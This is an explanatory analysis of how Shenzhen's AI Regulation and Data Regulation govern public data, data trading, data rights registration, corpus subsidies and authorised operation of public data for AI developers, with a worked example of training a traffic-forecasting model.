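The city's legislature passed the AI Regulation 14 months after the Data Regulation. Its five articles on data are in a chapter on industrial infrastructure, between the article on data centres and the one on computing power. Web searches up to December 2026 found no official interpretation of the law, so readers have to rely on the text to answer most questions.

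Article 29 requires the department for government services and data to build a "public data resource system" for the AI industry, in line with the overall plan for the city's public data. It builds on the planning and the catalogue in Articles 35 and 36 of the Data Regulation, and adds serving the AI industry to their purposes. It does not specify which datasets the system must contain.

**Article 30** has the market regulator and other departments set standards for public and industry data in AI applications, so that different systems can exchange the data. Article 61 of the Data Regulation already required the city to develop local standards for data quality, security and products. The Article 30 standards could help developers. For example, if two bus companies record stops and times in different formats, someone has to reconcile the records before a model can learn from both.

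Article 31 of the AI regulation requires the city government to build an open data platform. Article 50 of the Data Regulation had already ordered this, and the platform had existed since at least 2019. Article 31 adds a catalogue and rules for the "sharing" (共享) of public data in fields where AI is applied. In the Data Regulation, sharing takes place only between public bodies. If the word has the same meaning here, the AI catalogue would serve government departments but not companies. The South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub* reported that the city would both set sharing rules and open certain types of data to businesses. The basis for the second point is Article 31's final clause, which tells the city to promote "orderly" opening by class and grade, a weaker requirement than opening to the "maximum extent" under the Data Regulation's Article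 46.

Article 32 encourages people and organisations working on AI to use the platform to develop products and services. They could already do so because the Data Regulation opens the platform to everybody. The article gives them no priority and no additional data.

Article 33 of the AI Regulation promotes the circulation of data in the AI field and their development into "resources, assets and capital". It builds on the property interest and the right to profit in Articles 4 and 58 of the Data Regulation without enlarging either. Its second paragraph requires personal data to be de-identified, which CSET translates as "anonymize". The Chinese text in the legal database PKULaw confirms that the duty is de-identification, the weaker of the two. It has 去标识化, the PIPL's term for de-identification, where CSET gives 去标志化, which differs by one character. The duty applies unless laws or regulations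 provide otherwise, an exception that seems to bring in the waivers in Article 27 of the Data Regulation.

On the same day, 30 August 2022, the legislature adopted a third law, which goes slightly further than the Data Regulation in protecting company data. Article 23 of the *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Digital Economy Industry* (Standing Committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, 2024) protects data that companies obtain lawfully, whereas Article 4 of the Data Regulation mentions only products and services made from data. The new wording seems to cover raw data as well, although it creates no property right in that data. Article 20 of the new law encourages companies to offer their own data through the public platform.

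#### No entitlement to data and no rule on training

Both the Data Regulation and the AI Regulation treat data as an input to industry. Article 1 of the Data Regulation calls data a factor of production, and the AI Regulation covers data alongside networks and computing power. Neither law specifies how much data the city must release or by when, and neither gives AI developers a right of access. Articles 29 to 31 impose duties on the city (the Chinese uses 应当, "shall"), but the city could meet them with a small catalogue.

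Neither law mentions model training. The AI Regulation took effect four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its drafters were thinking mainly of AI products that use data, such as tools for reading medical images, rather than the text collections used to train language models. Training still falls under the Data Regulation, because Article 2 defines data processing broadly enough to include any use of data. But the general rules leave gaps, including whether a trained model is itself a "data product". If it is, Article 58 lets its developer profit from it, but Article 67 could forbid its sale if it contained personal data without authorisation. A model that can reproduce a customer's address arguably contains that address, but the regulation has no test for deciding this.

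### The departments in charge

Article 6 of the AI Regulation puts the industry and information technology department in charge of the AI industry. The department writes the development plan, which the city government approves (Article 7), and coordinates the work of other departments. The department for government services and data, which runs the catalogue, the platform and the big data centre, appears only in a long list of bodies that deal with AI within their own remits. The industry department can therefore promise developers more public data in a plan, but it needs the data department to provide it.

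The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *深圳市数据交易管理暂行办法* (2023) makes the development and reform department the general supervisor of data trading. The market regulator sets technical standards for AI data and can impose the fines in Article 94, while the cyberspace department coordinates the protection of personal data.

Article 5 of the AI Regulation requires the city government to set up a coordination mechanism for AI, and the departments would presumably settle disputes over data there. Separating the departments' responsibilities also has advantages, because the data department is responsible for the security and quality of public records and has less reason than an industry department to release them simply because companies want them.

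The data department has since taken on part of AI policy. Article 43 of the AI Regulation has the industry department publish lists of needs that AI companies could meet. But the data department, now called the Government Services and Data Administration, published the July 2026 list of government uses, and 樊 reported that two more lists would follow that year. Article 39 of the digital economy law supports this role by having the data department coordinate the opening of "application scenarios" in public administration to companies.

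### An example: building a traffic model

Suppose a Shenzhen company runs a navigation app and wants to train a model that forecasts congestion on each main road. It plans to sell the forecasts to delivery firms. Different rules apply to each of its four sources of data.

Bus and metro timetables are public data under Article 2 because the operators provide public transport. If the city has classed them as unconditionally open (Article 48), the company can download them or fetch them through a programming interface (Article 50), normally for free (Article 47). Article 32 of the AI Regulation encourages this use but adds no further permission. The company may also include these timetables in a product for sale, since the only public data that Article 67 bars from sale is data the city has not lawfully opened.

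The city has made records of individual metro trips conditionally open. Under Article 49, the catalogue must state how the company can get access and what it may do with the records. If the company has to work in the secure environment, it would train that part of the model there and take away the result. The rules on personal data also apply if the records still contain card numbers that could be traced to passengers. The city might avoid this by releasing only hourly totals for each station, but then the model could not learn how individual passengers change lines. If the city closed the records altogether, neither the Data Regulation nor Articles 29 to 31 of the AI Regulation would let the company demand them.

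A logistics company can sell a dataset of lorry speeds on a trading platform or directly (Article 65), and it may profit from the sale if it processed the data lawfully (Article 58). If the dataset identifies drivers, the company needs authorisation under Article 67, and the buyer must follow the rules on personal data and the terms of any agreement (Article 60). The buyer should check these points before paying, because Article 94 punishes those who "trade" data unlawfully, which may include buyers, and Article 75 requires every data processor to keep records that show a lawful source.

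The location histories of the app's own users fall under chapter two of the Data Regulation. The PIPL counts a person's movements as sensitive information, so the company needs express consent (Article 18). Users who agreed only to navigation would have to consent again before their histories could be used for training (Article 16). If the company gives the histories to a university that is helping to build the model, it must sign an agreement with the university (Article 59). It must also de-identify the data first, under both Article 26 and the AI Regulation's Article 33, unless an exception applies.

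Once the model works, the company can sell its forecasts under Article 58. A forecast that a road will be slow at six o'clock contains no personal data, so the ban on trading such data does not apply. If a delivery firm also asked for the location histories behind the forecasts, the company would need its users' authorisation to sell them.

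## Building a supply of training data, 2023–2026

Neither the Data Regulation nor the AI Regulation entitles AI developers to data, so developers depend on data that public bodies open or companies sell. From 2023 the city tried to increase that supply with rules for its data exchange, a register of rights in data, and subsidies for companies that buy or open training data. National policy then added authorised operation, in which a government licenses an operator to turn public data into products for the market.

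### Rules for the data exchange

The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's 2023 measures on data trading cite the Data Regulation as part of their legal basis. They apply only to trading on exchanges that the city government has approved, such as the Shenzhen Data Exchange. Companies that trade data directly with each other, as Article 65 of the Data Regulation allows, do not have to follow them.

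A seller must qualify as a "data merchant" (数据商) or find one to sponsor it. Before listing a product, the merchant files a compliance report from an outside firm and states where the data came from and which uses the source authorised. The buyer states its industry, the data it needs and its purpose. The exchange checks this information, reviews the contract and provides an environment where buyers can test samples, which helps them judge a dataset before they buy it.

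Buyers may use the data only for the agreed purpose. For example, a company that bought call recordings to build a banking chatbot would need the seller's agreement before using them to train a general speech model.

The measures also ban data that identify a specific person without other data. De-identified records meet this rule, but they are still personal data, so Article 67 of the Data Regulation requires authorisation to sell them. Coded patient records, for example, could meet the exchange's rule and still be unlawful to sell without authorisation.

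The measures took effect on 1 March 2023 and were valid for three years, so they expired at the end of February 2026 unless the city extended them. The Data Regulation's trading articles have no expiry date.

### Registering rights in data

The commission's *深圳市数据产权登记管理暂行办法* (2023), interim measures on registering data property rights, took effect on 1 July 2023 and also cite the Data Regulation. They let companies document the property interest that Article 4 of that law had left vague, and went further than Article 4 by covering raw data as well as data products. Companies could register the three separate rights in the national proposal of December 2022.

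To register a dataset of lorry speeds, for example, a logistics company first had to agree on the entry with anyone else who had an interest in the data. An outside firm then examined whether the data were genuine and lawful, and the company submitted the firm's report with proof of the source. The registry checked the paperwork, published the application and issued a certificate. It had to refuse data that the applicant had obtained unlawfully, data whose ownership was in dispute, and "core" data important to national security or the economy.

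If the company later licensed the dataset to an AI developer, the developer could register the licence. Both could use their certificates as evidence in trading, borrowing, accounting and arbitration. A competitor that thought the entry was wrong could have an objection recorded, but the objection lapsed unless the competitor showed within 15 days that it had gone to court or arbitration.

The certificate could not create a new property right, because the Legislation Law reserves that subject for national law. It served only as evidence, and its weight depended largely on a report supplied by the applicant.

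#### The national scheme that followed

The registration measures ceased to apply on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. USITO's *NDA released the Guidelines for Data Property Rights Registration (Trial)* reported that the National Data Administration, the central government's data agency, released nationwide registration guidelines three days later. National Law Review's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026) noted that the April draft of these guidelines followed pilots in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen and proposed no new enforcement right.

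The final text, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* (2026), does not convert Shenzhen certificates into national ones. A registry may simplify the procedure only if the earlier review covered the same points. The two schemes differ as follows.

| | Shenzhen, 2023–2026 | National guidelines, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the data | An outside firm; the registry checks the paperwork | The registry's own full-time reviewers |
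| Who runs the registry | A body under the city's development and reform commission | Bodies that the National Data Administration selects on a province's recommendation |
| How long a registration lasts | Not specified | Normally up to five years, renewable |
| How long the registry keeps records | At least 30 years | At least 20 years |

Approved registries can work anywhere in China, so a Shenzhen company does not need one in its own city.

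The guidelines also cover data that developers scrape from the web. A developer can register the rights to hold and use publicly available data if it did not break into a network, disrupt a service, get around effective technical protection or harm anyone's lawful rights. It can register the right to market a product made from the data only if the product does not substantially replace what the source offers. A company that scraped restaurant reviews might register a right to use them for training, but not a right to market a rival review site. The registry must check that any personal information complies with the PIPL, so registration does not replace consent. A contractor that labels images for a client normally cannot register any rights in them.

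Zhou had warned that a formal data right would let several parties block each other. The guidelines avoid part of this problem by letting several parties hold the same right in the same data without excluding one another. But if companies combine their data under a contract that does not specify who holds which rights, each needs the others' consent to register the right to market the result.

Government bodies cannot register data they collect in their official work. Utilities and public transport operators usually can register data from their services, although the Data Regulation treats the same data as public. A metro operator could therefore hold a property certificate for passenger counts that the Data Regulation requires it to open as far as the law permits. The guidelines make an exception where other rules provide otherwise, so the duty to open the data probably still applies.

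Shenzhen has also drafted rules for a separate register of data as intellectual property, which the 2023 measures excluded. The market regulator's consultation draft, *深圳市数据知识产权登记管理办法（试行）*, again cites the Data Regulation. It would cover data that have practical value and have been processed according to set rules.

### Corpus vouchers

A corpus is a body of text, images or other data prepared for training AI models. Shenzhen uses "corpus vouchers" (语料券) to subsidise companies that buy corpora or open their own to others. The vouchers are based on a 2024 city policy to make Shenzhen a "pioneer city" in AI. The industry department was still running another fund under that policy in 2026, according to its *打造人工智能先锋城市项目扶持计划操作规程* (2026).

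The vouchers let a company recover up to 30% of what it spends on corpora in a year, with a maximum of 2 million yuan, according to the application guide from the city's Government Services and Data Administration (深圳市政务服务和数据管理局, *2026年深圳市人工智能语料券专项资金申报指南*, 2026).

| Spending on corpora | 30% of spending | Maximum subsidy | Minimum cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million yuan | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 3.5 million |
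| 10 million yuan | 3 million | 2 million | 8 million |

The subsidy reaches its cap when a company's purchases total about 6.67 million yuan. Further purchases are unsubsidised, so a company that spends 10 million yuan recovers at most 20%. Officials may award less than the maximum, because they score applications on the amount spent, the volume of data and the results.

To get the purchase subsidy, a company must buy corpora from an unrelated seller through a data exchange that the provincial or city government has approved. It must use them in Shenzhen to develop or apply large AI models, and the project cannot be government-funded. The Data Regulation also allows direct sales, but developers who buy directly or collect their own data get no subsidy. The subsidy therefore steers developers towards the exchange and its compliance checks.

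Companies can also earn a reward by opening corpora on the city's open data platform. The 2026 guide has two levels of reward, and a company qualifies for a level by meeting any one of its thresholds.

| Type of data | Reward of up to 400,000 yuan | Reward of 400,000 to 1 million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Text for pre-training | 100,000 entries | 60 million entries |
| Labelled text | 10,000 entries | 600,000 entries |
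| Instruction sets or images | 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Audio or video | 100 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Structured data | 100,000 entries | 10 million entries |
| Multimodal data for robots | 10,000 entries | 50,000 entries |

These thresholds favour robotics. To move from the lower level to the higher, a company needs 600 times as much pre-training text but only five times as much multimodal robot data. This fits the city's industrial policy, which calls for open datasets for robots. The owner of a large text corpus has less reason to take part, because it can earn at most 1 million yuan for 60 million or more entries, must keep the data up to date for at least a year, and may earn more by selling the corpus.

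A company that "opens" its corpus can still limit access, because the application form lets it specify who may use the data and for what purpose. The company also needs authorisation for any personal information or business secrets in the data, and a compliance report from an exchange or law firm.

The guide gives no total budget, and a web search in December 2026 found neither a budget nor any record of recipients or payments. Applications for the 2026 round closed on 10 November. The administration has 90 working days to decide, so it may not publish its list of proposed recipients until spring 2027.

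### Authorised operation of public data

Vouchers do not help developers get public records that the city keeps closed. *关于加快公共数据资源开发利用的意见* (2024), issued in September 2024 by the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, encourages local governments to license such data to operators. Products for public administration and public welfare should be free under certain conditions. Operators can charge for products that serve industry, at government-guided prices.

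The National Data Administration's *公共数据资源授权运营实施规范（试行）* (2025) sets out the procedure for authorising operators of public data, in force since 1 March 2025. The local government draws up a plan and chooses an operator by tender, negotiation or another competitive method, normally for no more than five years. The operator processes the data and must offer the results to the market fairly. It cannot help develop further products from those it has delivered, which should stop it from competing with its own customers. The *公共数据资源登记管理暂行办法*, a set of national measures on registering public data, requires the public body that holds the data to register what it puts into such a scheme.

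#### Selling products and free opening

Authorised operation can coexist with the Data Regulation within limits. Article 47 makes opened public data free, while Article 58 lets companies profit from products they make from data. If privacy or security keeps the original records closed, an operator can sell a lawful product based on them without depriving the public of free data.

The conflict arises when a government licenses data that Article 46 requires it to open. Article 47 allows charges only where national law provides for them. The 2024 policy and the 2025 rules are neither laws nor administrative regulations, so they cannot authorize these charges. They also give officials a financial reason to keep a dataset closed.

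Article 67 adds a further limit by banning the sale of unopened public data. The 2023 trading measures seem to have been drafted with this problem in mind. They encourage trade in authorised-operation products that have lost their "public character" (公共属性), but do not specify how much processing that takes. A credit score based on government records probably qualifies, but hospital scans with the names removed, the kind of material a developer would want for training, are much closer to the original data.

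#### Longhua's draft plan

Longhua, a manufacturing district in northern Shenzhen, has drafted a plan to license its public data to a single operator for five years, starting with finance, trade, health and urban administration. The undated consultation draft, *龙华区公共数据资源授权运营实施方案（试行）*, cites the Data Regulation and standards from 2025.

Only one of the 11 planned products is for training AI: a large model for traditional Chinese medicine, which would be trained on X-ray images of patients with conditions such as frozen shoulder and arthritis. Privacy rules would normally keep these images off the open platform, so the scheme could give developers data they could not otherwise get. Under the draft's principle for sensitive data, developers compute on the originals within the district's systems, where the data stays. This also reduces the problem with Article 67, because the developer would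 take away a trained model and not the images.

Other items on the list look suitable to release as free open data, such as the number of buildings in each subdistrict, the boundaries of "urban villages" (former villages that the city has grown around) and the addresses of high-tech companies. The draft allows charges for products that serve industry and has the district's development and reform bureau supervise a ceiling on the operator's revenue. If Longhua licensed these datasets without also opening them, the plan would be hard to reconcile with Article 46. The operator could still charge for analysis, such as maps of industrial clusters, if the underlying data were free.

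The draft also covers trained models, which the Data Regulation does not mention. An operator that leaves the scheme must return the data and destroy "derived models" (衍生模型) within 30 days. This applies to the departing operator, but the draft does not settle what happens to models that its partners trained or its customers bought. A medical device company would need to know this before building a product on such a model.

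Longhua already has some experience selling data products. A loan product that uses records of government subsidies to assess small technology companies has supported more than 300 million yuan in lending, and the district has listed it on the Shenzhen Data Exchange. Banks evidently find public data useful, but they need a few reliable facts about each company, while developers of large models need data in bulk.

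### How much data the city opens and trades

Mayor Qin Weizhong's *政府工作报告* (2026), delivered in February, puts the public data that Shenzhen has opened at 2.86 billion records. It lists the figure among the achievements of 2025 but does not specify whether it is a total or that year's addition. Longhua's draft says the district's own data platform holds about 9 billion raw records from some 90 city and district departments. Many of those records must stay closed to protect privacy, and a record can be anything from a single sensor reading to a company's whole licence. Still, the comparison suggests that the city has opened only a small part of what it holds.

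Shenzhen's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, *深圳市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), sets a target of more than 8,000 open public datasets by 2030. The Data Regulation sets no numerical target. Officials could meet the plan's target with many small lists of little use for training, like the dog licences that Futian released in 2019.

According to Longhua's draft, the Shenzhen Data Exchange had handled 13.358 billion yuan in trades by September 2024, including 245 million yuan in cross-border trades. A web search found no later total. Trading there has probably grown since then, because the national value of trade in companies' data products and services rose by 39.8% in 2025, according to 每经网's *2025年我国企业数据产品和服务交易额同比增长39.8%* (2026).

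None of these figures measures how much AI developers use the data. The exchange's total can include data services and software tools as well as datasets, and a count of open records does not show who downloads them. The list of voucher recipients should be better evidence, because applicants for the purchase subsidy must document which corpora they bought and how they used them.

### Amendments and pending rules

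The Data Regulation's penalty articles were still in use under their original numbers in February 2026, when the market regulator began applying its new scale of fines. This is good evidence that the legislature had not rewritten those articles by then, but it does not rule out later changes, or changes to the rest of the law or to the AI Regulation.

National policy may fill one of the gaps in both laws. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data rules for AI, with twelve measures in three areas, according to Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). The measures would apply the system of data property rights to AI and address the use of data for both training and inference, when a finished model produces answers. They would also clarify the relationship between data processors and their contractors, clarify who is liable when data change hands,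 and require AI companies to manage the risks of their models' output.

The draft treats data differently depending on its source, according to Yicai's *国家数据局征求意见 推动完善数据规则以赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). It would "support" training on data a company has collected or generated, promote "orderly" use of data derived from other data, and promote "lawful and compliant" use of data obtained under an agreement. A navigation company would therefore have the clearest backing for training on its own traffic measurements. Whether it could train on a dataset it had bought would probably still depend on the contract.

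The draft also encourages companies to pay for data, and the corpus vouchers subsidise those payments. But because opinions of this kind are policy, they cannot remove the PIPL's consent requirements, which would still apply to any location histories among the navigation company's measurements.

Guangdong, Shenzhen's province, is preparing its own AI regulation. Southcn's *构建人工智能发展制度框架 广东这份法规等你提意见* (2026) reported in September that the draft was open for comment. A provincial regulation would also apply in Shenzhen and could add duties or support on subjects the city's laws do not cover, such as model training. But where Shenzhen has used its special economic zone power to depart from a provincial rule, the Legislation Law gives the city's version priority within the zone.
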